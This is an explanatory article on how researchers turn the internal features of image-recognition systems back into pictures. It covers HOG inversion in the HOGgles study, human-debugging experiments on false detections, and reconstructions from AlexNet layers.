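# Seeing what a recognition model sees: human-readable renderings of machine vision

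## How recognition systems represent images, and how a representation becomes a picture

An image-recognition system identifies what a photograph shows. It first computes a list of numbers from the pixels, then turns that list into an answer such as "car". The list can have thousands of entries, and nobody can read it directly. A rendering is a picture that researchers make from those numbers so that people can see what information the system had and judge why it gave its answer, especially when the answer was wrong.

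Turning a representation back into a picture is an older idea than today's neural networks. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) trace it to 2001, when Oliva and Torralba recovered images from a coarse numerical description of a scene. They credit Weinzaepfel and others with the first reconstruction from SIFT, a popular set of hand-designed image measurements, in 2011. The basic method for making the picture has changed much less since then than recognition systems have.

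### Classifying and detecting

"Recognition" covers two tasks, in which programs make different kinds of errors. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) defines both for ImageNet, the yearly competition that became the field's standard test. In image classification, the program names what is in the photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. In object detection, it must also draw a box around every instance of every target category. *OverFeat* (2013), which describes an early network for both tasks, explains that a photograph in the detection task may contain any number of objects, including none, and that the scoring penalises false positives.

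A classifier makes an error when it assigns the wrong label. A detector can also raise a false alarm, such as reporting a car in a patch of image that contains none. False alarms first led people to make renderings of detector features.

### From pixels to an answer

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The encoder is the part of the system that turns these into a feature vector, the list of numbers the model uses to represent the image. If x is the image and f is the encoder, the feature vector is φ = f(x). The readout then turns the feature vector into an answer.

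Before neural networks became standard, people mostly designed the encoder by hand. A typical design, such as histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), measures how sharply and in which direction the brightness changes at each pixel, counts the directions within small square cells, and adjusts the counts to reduce the effect of contrast. Only the readout is learned, and it is often a single weighted sum. A car detector, for example, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products, and reports a car if the total passes a threshold.

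In 2012 AlexNet beat every earlier method on ImageNet, and since then recognition systems have also learned their features in training. AlexNet is a convolutional network, a stack of layers in which each layer slides many small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Training sets the filter weights. The network changes negative responses to zero, and some layers keep only the largest response in each neighbourhood, so the maps of responses get smaller in later layers.

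A channel is the map that one filter produces. A unit is either a whole channel or a single number in a layer, and its value rises for some images and not for others. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) notes both usages. Units in higher layers depend on more of the image. In AlexNet, a number in the first layer depends on a patch 11 pixels wide, while a number in the fifth convolutional layer depends on a patch 163 pixels wide, according to *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015).

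Hand-designed and learned encoders are more alike than this history suggests. Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt HOG, a hand-designed encoder, out of convolutional-network parts, and its output was numerically indistinguishable from that of the reference code. Its filters were much sparser and simpler than learned ones. Because of this similarity, the same method can make pictures from both kinds of encoder.

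*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the other common design, the vision transformer. The model cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector with a learned linear map. It adds a position code to each vector to mark where the patch came from, and adds one extra vector, the classification token, to the sequence. The sequence then passes through a series of layers, twelve in the base version. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mix of all the vectors in the sequence, and a small network then processes each vector separately. The final state of the classification token represents the whole image.

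A convolutional network is wired so that nearby pixels combine first and a shifted object produces a shifted response. A vision transformer has very little of this structure built in and has to learn it from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues use this to explain why their models were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size after training on ImageNet alone, but matched or beat the best convolutional networks after training on 14 to 300 million images.

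Today one encoder often serves many readouts. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained an encoder of about 7 billion parameters without labels and then froze it. A linear classifier on top gave the right ImageNet category for 88.4% of the validation images. A detector of 100 million parameters, on top of the same frozen encoder, reached a mean average precision of 65.6 on the COCO detection test. (That measure runs to 100 and falls with missed objects, badly placed boxes and false alarms.)

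The linear readout is very simple. In *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026), it is a single layer that maps the feature vector to 1,000 category scores. A technical appendix to *CanViT* (2026) describes training classifiers for the smaller DINOv3 encoders on stored feature vectors, without loading the images, to save computing time. These classifiers could therefore use only the information that the encoders had kept.

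### Many images, one feature vector

Suppose a camera has two pixels and an encoder computes a single feature, the first pixel minus the second. The pairs (5, 3) and (9, 7) both give 2, as does every other pair in which the first pixel is brighter by 2. The encoder is therefore many-to-one, and no readout can tell these pairs apart, because it receives a 2 each time.

Designers often want a feature to give the same value for different inputs. The pair (9, 7) is (5, 3) with four units of extra light, and a car detector should give the same answer at noon and at dusk. But different pairs produce the feature value 2, so anyone drawing a picture of that value has to choose a pair based on something other than the feature.

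Real encoders are many-to-one on a larger scale. AlexNet reduces about 150,000 pixel values to 1,000 numbers just before its final probabilities. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) recovered five visibly different pictures from one such code, all of which produce practically the same network output.

A longer feature vector can still lose information about the image. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, give the example of a base-size vision transformer from CLIP, a family of encoders trained on images paired with text. It turns a 224 by 224 photograph into 14 × 14 × 768 feature values, or 150,528, the same as the number of pixel values in the photograph. How much information about the image those features keep still depends on the training. The researchers also compared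 SigLIP and SigLIP2, two encoders with identical architecture that differ mainly in their training objectives, and got better reconstructions from SigLIP2 at every image size they tried.

### The general recipe

Inversion means finding an image whose feature vector matches a given one. Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote it in 2014 as a minimisation. Find the image x that makes this total as small as possible:

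‖f(x) − φ‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures the mismatch between the features the encoder computes for the candidate image x and the target features φ. It is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries, so it is zero when the features match exactly.

The second term is the prior, the assumption about what natural images look like. The penalty R(x) is small for images with the regularities of photographs and large for images without them. The prior supplies whatever the features left out, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

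The two-pixel camera shows what the prior does. Let brightness run from 0 to 10, let the target feature be 2, and let R be the squared distance of each pixel from mid-grey, 5, summed over the two pixels. With λ = 0, every pair with a difference of 2 scores zero, so the choice among them is arbitrary. With λ = 0.1, the best pair is about (5.95, 4.05). The original may well have been (9, 7), so the middling brightness in the rendering comes entirely from the prior. With λ = 1, the best pair is about (5.67, 4.33), whose difference is only 1.33, so the heavier prior has moved the picture away from the target feature.

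For a real encoder, nobody can solve this on paper. The usual procedure starts from random noise, so that φ is the only information about the original photograph. It calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the total, adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower the total, and repeats. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran about 300 rounds.

The priors were simple. One keeps pixel values within a normal range. Another, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patches. Raising its exponent from 1 to 2 removed isolated spikes from the reconstructions but blurred their sharp edges. A soft edge in such a rendering may therefore come from the prior rather than the network.

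They also varied the weight of the prior with depth. For AlexNet, it counted 300 times as heavily, relative to the match, in the deepest layers as in the early ones. They report that this strong prior hardly worsened the match for deep layers. Still, differences between pictures from early and deep layers may reflect the change in the prior as well as the change in layer.

A strong prior is useful because people find the results easier to look at. In the same paper, 13 people new to this line of research compared pairs of inversions made with no prior, a weak one or a strong one, and picked the image "whose content is more easily understood". They preferred images made with at least a weak prior at every layer tested, and much preferred the strong one for very deep layers. The study was small, and it measured which picture seemed clearer, not whether people could correctly say what the original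 showed.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to go from features to pixels, which is faster than running a new search for every image. Allakhverdov and colleagues do the same for modern encoders, with 115,000 training photographs. Their formula has no R(x), but the training photographs still supply a prior. Mahendran and Vedaldi object that such a network may return an average of all the images that fit the features. With the two-pixel camera, for example, if (5, 3) and (9, 7) turn up equally often in training, the guess with the smallest squared error is (7, 5), a pair that never occurred.

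### Three kinds of picture

Inversion starts from the feature vector of one image and produces a picture of what that vector retains. It suits questions about a single decision, such as why a detector fired on a particular patch.

Activation maximisation needs no photograph. It replaces the mismatch term with the activation of a single unit and searches for an image that makes that activation as high as possible. The resulting picture is called a feature visualisation. The prior is at least as important here, because in some networks scaling up all the pixel values is enough to raise the activation, and without a limit the search would never converge.

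Other pictures are based on a photograph and shown to people, whose answers are the result of the experiment. A model metamer is an image synthesised to produce nearly the same activations as a given photograph at a chosen layer, though it may look different. The computation is close to inversion, but the experimenter wants to know whether people still recognise the object. Many adversarial images are instead made by altering a photograph, perhaps too slightly for people to notice, until the model gives an answer that most people would call wrong.

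A heatmap, or saliency map, marks where a model responded in a particular image, usually by colouring the regions that most influenced its answer. It does not show what the model represented there.

### What to ask of a rendering

Three questions apply to every case: is the picture faithful to the model, can people read it, and does it explain an error?

For an inversion, part of the first question can be tested directly by feeding the picture back through the encoder and measuring how close its features come to φ. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured their error in features rather than pixels because they counted an image as a success if it had the same features as the original, even if the image itself differed. A feature visualisation is harder to check. Geirhos and colleagues call a method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test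 images, and they built networks in which this happens.

Measuring readability requires experiments with people, preferably ones that ask viewers to name the object or predict the model's response, because a vivid picture can still mislead.

Explaining an error means finding which part of the system caused it. Suppose a detector reports a car where there is none. If the features of that patch are the same as those of a real car, the encoder caused the error, because no readout could separate the two, however much data it was trained on. If the features clearly differ from those of real cars, the readout is the likely cause. Vondrick and colleagues use renderings to argue that many false alarms are of the first kind. Their argument requires the renderings to be faithful to the features, but a prior learned from photographs can add car-like detail that the features never contained.

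## HOGgles: turning gradient histograms back into images to explain false detections

Around 2010, PASCAL was the standard test collection for object detectors. In one of its photographs, one of the best detectors of the time labeled a patch of sea water as a car, with a high score. In 2013, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues set out to explain this error in *HOGgles*.

Some researchers blamed errors like this one on the features, others on the training data, and a larger group on the learning algorithm. People who blame the data collect more photographs, and those who blame the algorithm look for a better way to set the weights. Neither effort helps if the features are at fault, as Vondrick and colleagues concluded they were for the false alarms they examined.

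Learned encoders replaced these detectors within a few years. Their scores are history now, and they matter here only for the argument about causes.

### What HOG keeps of an image

The detector used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). According to MIT News' *Teaching computers to see*, HOG usually divides an image into cells of eight by eight pixels and describes each cell with 32 numbers. A window of 10 by 10 cells therefore covers 6,400 pixels and produces 3,200 numbers.

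Suppose a cell contains the edge of a dark car roof against a bright sky. Along the roofline, the gradients (the directions in which brightness rises fastest) all point up towards the sky, so the cell gets a large count for "up" and small counts for other directions. HOG then rescales the counts by the amount of gradient nearby, so a faint edge in a low-contrast region counts about as much as a sharp edge in a high-contrast one.

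After this step, the histogram no longer shows where in the cell the roofline was. Moving the roofline up two pixels within the cell hardly changes it. The brightness of the roof and sky is also lost, and HOG does not explicitly record colour.

The rescaling can also reveal things that a person would miss. Vondrick and colleagues show a photograph of a man standing in a dark room. The rendering of its HOG features shows a wall, a lamp post and a chair behind him. Their gradients are present in the photograph but too faint to see. A false alarm can therefore come from real structure in the image that a person does not notice.

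The detector was the deformable parts model, which Felzenszwalb, Girshick, McAllester and Ramanan published in 2010. It is built from templates, which are grids of weights for summing the HOG numbers in a window. One coarse template, the root, covers the whole object, and finer templates cover its parts. Parikh and Zitnick studied a version with six parts in *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors* (2011). A part may sit away from its usual position, with a penalty that grows with the distance. For each window, the model places every part where its match score minus this penalty is highest, then adds up the results. Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues point out in *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015) that this is equivalent to trying an enormous number of rigid templates (about 10²⁰ in their models) and keeping the best score. Each of those templates is still a weighted sum of HOG numbers.

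### From histograms back to pixels

Researchers already had a usual diagram for HOG features, the HOG glyph. It puts a small star of strokes in each cell, with brighter strokes for directions with larger counts. The glyph shows the counts, but the viewer has to imagine what image would have produced them.

Inversion produces that image directly, and by 2013 researchers had done it for other features. The 2001 procedure for inverting gist, a coarse description of a scene, improved an image step by step. The 2011 reconstructions from SIFT used similar patches from a massive database. In 2012 d'Angelo and others recovered images from a family of binary features analytically, without a database. Each method suited one type of feature, and Vondrick and colleagues wanted one that would work for any feature and run fast enough to use when debugging a detector.

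They first tried to minimise the mismatch ‖f(x) − φ‖² by adjusting the pixels, where f now stands for HOG, but the results were poor. They attributed this to HOG's sensitivity to noise and to the many local minima, which are images that no small adjustment improves even though a much better match exists elsewhere.

The main method in HOGgles, paired dictionary learning, avoids computing HOG during the search. A dictionary is a collection of basic patterns, or atoms, that combine in weighted sums. The image dictionary U contains small pictures, and the feature dictionary V contains a corresponding HOG vector for each picture.

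To learn the dictionaries, the researchers took about a million image patches xᵢ and computed the HOG vector f(xᵢ) of each. They then looked for about 1,000 pairs of atoms, and a list of weights αᵢ for each patch, that make this total as small as possible:

Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Uαᵢ‖² + ‖f(xᵢ) − Vαᵢ‖² )

The first term measures how badly the weighted pictures reproduce the patch, and the second measures how badly the weighted HOG vectors reproduce its features. Both terms use the same weights, so an atom in V has to be a good HOG description of its partner in U.

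A limit on the sum of the absolute weights leaves most of them at zero, so each patch uses only a few atoms. Without a second limit, on the size of the atoms, the weights could shrink to meet the first limit while the atoms grew to compensate. The researchers treated each patch and its HOG vector as one long vector, which turned the task into a standard problem that existing software solved in a few hours.

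To invert a new HOG vector φ, the method finds the weights that best reproduce it from the feature dictionary:

α* = the α that minimises ‖Vα − φ‖², subject to ‖α‖₁ ≤ λ

Here ‖α‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and λ is the limit on that sum. The method then applies the same weights to the pictures to produce the rendering, Uα*. This took less than two seconds on a four-core processor.

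Suppose the dictionaries had only two pairs of atoms, one pairing a picture of a horizontal edge with the HOG vector (1, 0) and the other pairing a picture of a vertical edge with (0, 1). If the limit on the weights is loose, the HOG vector (3, 1) gives the weights 3 and 1, and the rendering is three parts horizontal edge to one part vertical edge. The vector doesn't record where in the cell the edges were, so the dictionary acts as the prior, and the edges appear where they are in its pictures.

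In *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, a 2012 preprint of the same work, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues explain that they could learn the real dictionaries only for patches of 5 by 5 cells. To render a larger window, they inverted every such patch inside it and averaged the pictures where they overlapped.

The method minimises the mismatch between φ and Vα, not between φ and the HOG features of the finished picture, so a good match in the dictionary does not guarantee that the picture has the right features. Vondrick and colleagues checked this by computing HOG on a rendering, inverting the result, and repeating. Each round lost a little fine detail, but the picture stayed much the same. They showed this with example images and did not report a numerical feature error.

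They compared the method with three simpler ones:

- Exemplar LDA trains a crude detector on the one HOG vector to invert, runs it over a large collection of photographs, and averages the patches with the highest scores. Each match is wrong, but together they resemble the original.
- Ridge regression treats pixels and HOG values as jointly normal and returns the most likely image, which takes one matrix multiplication. The result is blurred because it averages over every position an edge could have had in its cell.
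- Direct optimisation searches for an image whose HOG features match, but only among combinations of patterns typical of photographs. It recovers sharp detail and adds noise.

Even the paired dictionaries did not recover everything that HOG retains. The researchers also ran a program that drew random triangles and kept each one only if it improved the reconstruction. After a few days, the result showed more fine detail than the paired dictionaries produced. Some of the blur in the standard renderings therefore comes from the inversion method rather than from HOG.

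### Several images for one vector

A single rendering gives no hint of the other images that fit the same HOG vector. In the 2015 journal version, Vondrick and colleagues extended the method to produce a set of images that match the features but look different from one another. They minimise

Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − φ‖² + γ Σⱼ<ᵢ S(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of images and S is their similarity, (xᵢᵀ A xⱼ)². The matrix A determines which differences count. It can compare the images pixel by pixel, or compare only their edges, their average colours or one chosen region. Because of the square, a photographic negative counts as similar to the original, so reversing light and dark does not pass for diversity. A larger γ gives more varied images that match the features less well.

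Solving for all the images together is hard, so the method again uses paired dictionaries and finds one image at a time, penalizing each one for resembling the earlier ones. When the penalty's weight γ is 0, it reduces to the 2013 method.

In the alternative images for the HOG vector of a man, his head and a vertical edge in the background shifted slightly, as one would expect from a feature that discards position within a cell. Vondrick and colleagues ran most of their diversity tests on neural network features, which leave more of the image undetermined.

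A set of images would also have been useful for the sea water. If the car shape appeared in every image that matched the features, that would be better evidence than a single picture that the shape came from HOG. The HOGgles paper does not report such a test.

### Could people read the renderings?

Vondrick and colleagues took 2,000 windows from PASCAL, each containing an object from one of 20 categories. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw a rendering of a window and chose a category. Three people judged each window, and all workers first had to pass a training course and an exam. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

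The researchers also measured how well each rendering correlated, pixel by pixel, with the original photograph. A score of 1 means a perfect match, apart from overall brightness and contrast.

| Picture shown | Viewers' accuracy | Pixel correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Paired dictionaries | 38.3% | 0.637 |
| Direct optimisation | 35.5% | 0.620 |
| Exemplar LDA | 28.2% | 0.671 |
| Ridge regression | 25.8% | 0.656 |
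| HOG glyph | 19.1% | not measured |
| HOG glyph, read by vision PhD students | 23.3% | not measured |

The online workers gave twice as many correct answers with paired dictionaries as with the glyph, the diagram researchers looked at every day. Computer vision PhD students at MIT did only slightly better with the glyph than the workers did, and worse than the workers did with any of the inversions. According to the full table in the 2015 version, the students identified no sheep or sofas.

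Exemplar LDA came closest to the original pixels but was much less legible than paired dictionaries. Cats were an extreme case. Exemplar LDA's renderings of them had a correlation of 0.749 with the originals, the highest for any method and category, yet viewers named only 21.9% correctly. Direct optimisation had a lower correlation for cats, 0.687, but viewers named 38.1% correctly. Blurring explains much of this. An average of many plausible images stays close to the right brightness at every pixel, but it smears the outlines that people use to recognise an object.

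Recognition with paired dictionaries also varied widely between categories. Viewers recognised 68.2% of television monitors and 67.6% of people, but only 9.1% of potted plants. Direct optimisation beat paired dictionaries in nine of the 20 categories. Viewers recognised bicycles better from the plain glyph than from any inversion, probably because of the wheels' circular gradients, as Vondrick and colleagues suggest. Even with the best method, most answers were wrong. The test did not show people the original windows, so it cannot separate information that HOG discarded from information that the rendering failed to show.

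Categories that people found easy to recognise in the renderings also tended to be easy for the parts-based detector, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Vondrick and colleagues take this to suggest that people can predict a detector's performance by looking at HOG renderings. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because some categories may be harder for any observer, with or without HOG. Without the same correlation for ordinary photographs, we cannot tell how much of the 0.77 is due to HOG features.

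### What the false alarms looked like

The researchers then ran the deformable parts model on PASCAL photographs and rendered the features of some high-scoring false detections. The model had detected chairs in patches showing buses, people in patches showing cherries, and a car in sea water. These errors are baffling in the photographs, but the rendered patches look like chairs, people and a car. MIT News describes a photograph of an aeroplane over a forest in which a standard detector reports a person. The rendering of that photograph resembles a blurry woman sitting at a vanity mirror.

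*HOGgles* presents a page of such renderings for people, chairs and cars. Vondrick and colleagues ask readers to guess which are false alarms, though all of them are. They conclude that these false alarms would probably persist with a better learning algorithm or more data.

Vondrick and colleagues also rendered the detector's learned templates, using only the positive weights, and a viewer can often tell the category from the picture. On the *HOGgles* project page, they describe a demonstration in which visitors inside a black box try to move around a room while seeing only HOG renderings of it.

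The researchers needed people to judge thousands of renderings to establish how often false alarms look like real objects, because striking examples can't show how common the resemblance is.

### People in place of the detector

Parikh and Zitnick had called this kind of experiment "human debugging" in *Human-Debugging of Machines*. People take over one component of a system while the rest stays the same. If the results improve a lot, that component was a bottleneck.

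Parikh and Zitnick divided a parts-based person detector into four stages: computing features, finding body parts, judging their arrangement, and removing duplicate detections using context. For the second stage, workers saw small patches of a photograph in random order and labelled each a head, torso, leg and so on. Software could then continue from their labels.

Finding parts was the weakest stage. On 100 PASCAL photographs, human part labels raised average precision by as much as 0.24, while human judgement of the arrangement made no consistent difference. (The standard detector's average precision on these photographs was about 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards ranking real objects above false alarms.)

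Parikh and Zitnick also restricted what the workers could see. The workers detected people almost as well without colour or at lower resolution. They did significantly worse when shown only the gradients, adjusted for local contrast much as in HOG, especially with the PASCAL photographs. This suggests that gradients omit useful information, even before HOG discards their exact positions.

Vondrick and colleagues used the same approach to test HOG. They collected about 5,000 windows per category from the top detections of the deformable parts model. About 20% contained the object, and the rest were false alarms. The researchers showed 25 workers a HOG rendering of each window, at the resolution the model used, and asked whether it showed the object. The share of "yes" answers became the window's score, so the researchers could compute average precision for both the workers and the model on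 the same windows.

| Category | People, HOG renderings | Deformable parts model |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Chair | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Cat | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Person | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Vondrick and colleagues call the result for cars a tie between people and the model, and suggest that car detection on HOG may have reached its limit. They describe people as slightly better at detecting chairs. Cat detection showed the most room for improvement. People did worse than the model at detecting human figures, and the researchers suspect this is because viewers tend to imagine such figures in abstract pictures.

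As a control, the researchers repeated the chair test with the original photographs, and average precision rose from 0.63 to 0.96. They attribute the difference to information that HOG discards. Some of the difference must come from the rendering, since the triangle program had shown that a better picture of the same features was possible. Still, the gap is large, and it is the study's best evidence that HOG loses information people need to recognise a chair.

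The choice of windows may have favoured the people. Every false alarm in the sample was a window the model had scored highly, so the sample contained many of the model's mistakes. It left out windows that the model had rejected but people might have taken for a chair. On whole photographs, the people's advantage might have been smaller.

People were well ahead of the algorithms on cats and chairs, a little behind on cars and clearly behind on the person category. MIT News reports that volunteers were better overall at identifying objects in the renderings, "but only slightly", and that their errors were very similar to those of computers. The similarity seems to refer to the correlation across categories, but two observers can find the same categories hard and still make mistakes on different images. The article also suggests that "the learning algorithms are just fine", which is hard to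 reconcile with the result for cats. People looking at a blurred version of the cat features could tell real cats from false alarms much better than the model could with the features themselves.

### Were the features to blame?

The researchers worded their claims more cautiously over time. In the 2012 preprint they wrote "we can conclude" that the false alarms would likely persist. In the 2013 paper they dropped those words but kept "the features are to blame". By 2015 Vondrick and colleagues had also dropped "accurate" from their description of the inversions as an "intuitive and accurate" visualisation, though they still held the features responsible.

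The argument has a gap because HOGgles examines false alarms chosen for their high detector scores. A high score means that the features fit the detector's template, and the car template itself looks like a car when rendered. Anything that fits it well is likely to look somewhat like a car too, whether the detector's weights are optimal or mediocre. Renderings of false alarms would therefore resemble real objects to some degree even if the learning algorithm had caused the errors.

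The study with people gives some evidence on whether a better readout could distinguish false alarms from real objects. If their renderings had looked the same, the workers could only have guessed, and their average precision would have been about 0.2, the share of windows that contained the object. Their scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.83, so many of the false alarms must have looked different from real objects, even in a blurred rendering. The claim may still hold for the handful of errors in the published examples, but it does not hold for the detector's top false alarms in general.

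The prior could have added some of the object-like structure, as it did with colour. When Vondrick and colleagues trained the dictionaries on colour patches, the renderings often had the right colours for grass and sky, although HOG does not explicitly encode colour. The method had learned which colours usually go with which textures. It could likewise turn a vague ripple into the edge of a windscreen because such edges are common in photographs.

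They guarded against this kind of bias in exemplar LDA by excluding the category of the object being inverted from its photograph collection. They mention no such exclusion for the paired dictionaries. But each dictionary atom covered only 5 by 5 cells, or about 40 by 40 pixels. In a larger window, the dictionary could supply a plausible edge or texture, but the arrangement of those pieces into a car would have to come mostly from the HOG features.

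The paper also treats people as the "ideal learning agent" and argues that if they cannot detect chairs from HOG, no algorithm will do much better. But its own results show that human performance is not an upper limit, since the deformable parts model beat people on cars and on the person category.

An earlier study, Parikh and Zitnick's *The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition* (2010), gave more reason for doubt. It compared people with ten standard learning algorithms, using the same features and training examples for both. People saw the feature values as a grid of coloured squares, so they couldn't use their knowledge of what the objects look like. They did consistently worse than the best algorithms and about as well as a simple one that copies the label of the most similar example. They also stopped improving after four to 16 training examples, while the algorithms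 kept improving with more.

Renderings look like photographs, so viewers can use their knowledge of the world to interpret them, which changes the task. This knowledge can help them recognize a blurred cat, but it can also lead them to see human figures that are not there. Parikh and Zitnick wrote in 2010 that getting a plausible upper limit for machines would require pictures that have the same visual features as natural images but that viewers could not connect to what they know. They considered such pictures exceedingly difficult to design.

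Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues ran a more direct test, keeping the HOG features fixed while varying the training data and the model. They collected about 81,000 labelled objects in 11 categories, roughly ten times the usual PASCAL training data, and trained detectors that choose the best of several rigid templates. For this type of detector, the gains faded quickly, at around ten templates with 100 examples each. If the steepest trend had continued, a motorbike detector would have needed about 10¹² examples to reach an average precision of 0.95.

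Changing the model did improve detection. On a face detection test, the best set of rigid templates reached an average precision of 0.76 with 900 training faces. A parts-based model using the same HOG features reached 0.91 with fewer than 200, although people had marked the positions of the facial landmarks in its training images. A version that learned the parts without those marks reached only 0.79. On buses, which had no marked landmarks, parts raised the score from 0.56 to about 0.63. Zhu and colleagues conclude that HOG is limited but that substantial gains were possible without changing it.

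The researchers also found errors that came from the learning algorithm alone. A single template trained on faces from all angles made about 900 mistakes on the training images, while one trained only on the frontal faces made 470 on the same images. The algorithm could have chosen the better weights when it trained on all the faces, but the hard examples led it to worse ones. In another experiment, extra training data made a detector less accurate until they adjusted a setting that controls how closely the weights fit the examples.

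These results weaken the general claim that better learning would not help, but the false alarms in *HOGgles* came from the deformable parts model, which already benefited from using parts. *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015) reports that tripling the training set improved a car detector of this type by only 1%. A different detector, made of many small detectors that each learn from one example, kept improving steadily as the same data grew, but it was still less accurate overall.

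Nobody can answer this question by calculating HOG's limit. That limit is the Bayes risk, the error that remains even for the best possible detector because different objects sometimes have the same features, and Zhu and colleagues note that they cannot compute it. The Bayes risk is no higher than the error of any detector that uses HOG, but it could be much lower, so a detector's failure doesn't show that the limit is poor.

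There is still a good case for blaming the features, supported by the chair control and by the drop in human performance when Parikh and Zitnick showed people only gradients. In their 2010 experiments, they varied the features, the algorithm and the amount of data, and the choice of features had the largest effect on machine accuracy wherever accuracy was reasonable. Some of that effect came from features that people had supplied by hand, such as whether an object is furry. They warn that a person may call something furry only after recognising it as a cat.

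The strongest support came later, from R-CNN, a detector that Girshick and others introduced in 2013. In the 2015 version, Vondrick and colleagues cite it as evidence that recent progress came from richer features. R-CNN replaced HOG with the features of a convolutional network and greatly improved detection. Its classifier was linear, no more elaborate than the ones people had used with HOG, so a better classifier cannot explain the improvement.

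But R-CNN changed several things at once. It examined a limited set of candidate regions instead of sliding a template across the whole image. Its network had also learned its features from more than a million labelled ImageNet photographs, so the better features were themselves a product of more data and a different learning algorithm. The three possible causes of false detections considered in 2013, features, data and learning algorithm, had been separate only because people designed HOG by hand. R-CNN's success shows that HOG was holding detectors back, but it cannot show that the sea water and the car were indistinguishable in HOG. Testing that would have required keeping HOG, training much stronger classifiers on it, and checking whether the same false alarms remained.

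## Reconstructing images from the features of neural networks

The definition of HOG shows what image information it discards. A trained network such as AlexNet has millions of weights instead of such a definition, so researchers had to find out by experiment what information its layers keep.

Two methods of inverting networks appeared about six months apart. Mahendran and Vedaldi searched for an image whose features matched those of the original, while Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network to predict the original image from its features. Their reconstructions from AlexNet's last layers differ in colour and position, largely because of this difference in aim.

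### Searching for one image that matches

Each search by Mahendran and Vedaldi produces one of the many images that a layer represents in almost the same way. When they inverted the last layers for a photograph of a flamingo, they got several copies of the bird and its parts, at different positions and sizes.

To measure the match, they divided the feature error by the average distance between the features of different photographs, so an error of 100% means that the picture is as far from its target as an unrelated photograph. For HOG, their method had an error of 28%, against 66% for the paired dictionaries of HOGgles. The poor match from HOGgles is another reason to be careful with its pictures of false alarms.

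They then inverted each layer of AlexNet for 100 photographs that were not in its training data. To their surprise, AlexNet was not much harder to invert than HOG. The error rarely exceeded 20%, and it averaged 8.5% in the last layer. The search recovered the photograph almost exactly from the first few layers. The pictures it recovered from the other convolutional layers were faithful but became fuzzier with depth. The last three layers are fully connected, so every number in them depends on the whole image. From these, the search recovered parts similar but not identical to those in the photograph.

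The 8.5% error in the last layer comes from the strong prior that Mahendran and Vedaldi used for deep layers. With a prior a hundred times weaker, the error fell to 5.3%. When they weakened the prior considerably, the reconstructed images matched the features very accurately but barely resembled photographs.

### Predicting the average image

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet, using the ImageNet training photographs. Training reduced the squared difference between the decoder's picture and the original photograph.

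Suppose many photographs x share one feature vector, and the decoder has to output a single picture g for all of them. Let m be the average of those photographs, and let E stand for averaging over them. Then

E‖x − g‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − g‖²

The decoder cannot change the first term on the right. The second term is zero when g equals m, so the best possible output is the average image, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected pre-image.

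Averaging causes blur wherever the features don't determine an exact position. Suppose an edge between black (0) and white (10) lies at column 20 in half of the matching photographs and at column 24 in the other half. In the average, the columns between these two positions have the value 5, so the sharp edge becomes a grey band four pixels wide. A wider band means that the features determine the edge's position less precisely.

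A weak decoder could also cause some of the blur. To check, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained AlexNet and the decoder together to reproduce photographs. This pair recovered the image almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer, so the decoder design was good enough. Much of the blur at that layer therefore came from the information AlexNet discards when trained for classification.

The pictures reconstructed from the convolutional layers of the ordinary AlexNet looked very similar to the originals, though they lost fine detail with depth. The error roughly doubled between the fifth convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. But even the pictures from the last layer, which holds 1,000 category scores, were blurry but had the right colours and the large objects in roughly the right places. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures from the higher layers were sharper, but colour and position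 were completely wrong.

To test whether the category scores preserve colour, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple in a photograph to green or blue and decoded the scores for each version. The decoded apples had the right colours. A decoder relying only on what apples usually look like in photographs would be very unlikely to produce a blue one.

The two results are compatible. The search stops at an inexact match, so it shows what can change while the features stay nearly the same. A change of colour may alter the last layer's scores by less than the remaining error. A decoder trained on a large collection of photographs uses the exact scores, and can learn that a small change in them usually goes with a different colour.

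AlexNet predicts the category with the largest score. When Dosovitskiy and Brox set the five largest scores to zero and decoded the rest, the picture was barely worse. Most of the information about the image was in the small scores of categories that the network did not predict. A person looking at the decoded picture therefore sees a lot that did not help determine the top category.

### What a decoder adds

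The same researchers also trained decoders on HOG features. Like the colour version of HOGgles, these decoders often guessed the right colours for sky, sea and grass. They left some areas grey and coloured a few wrongly.

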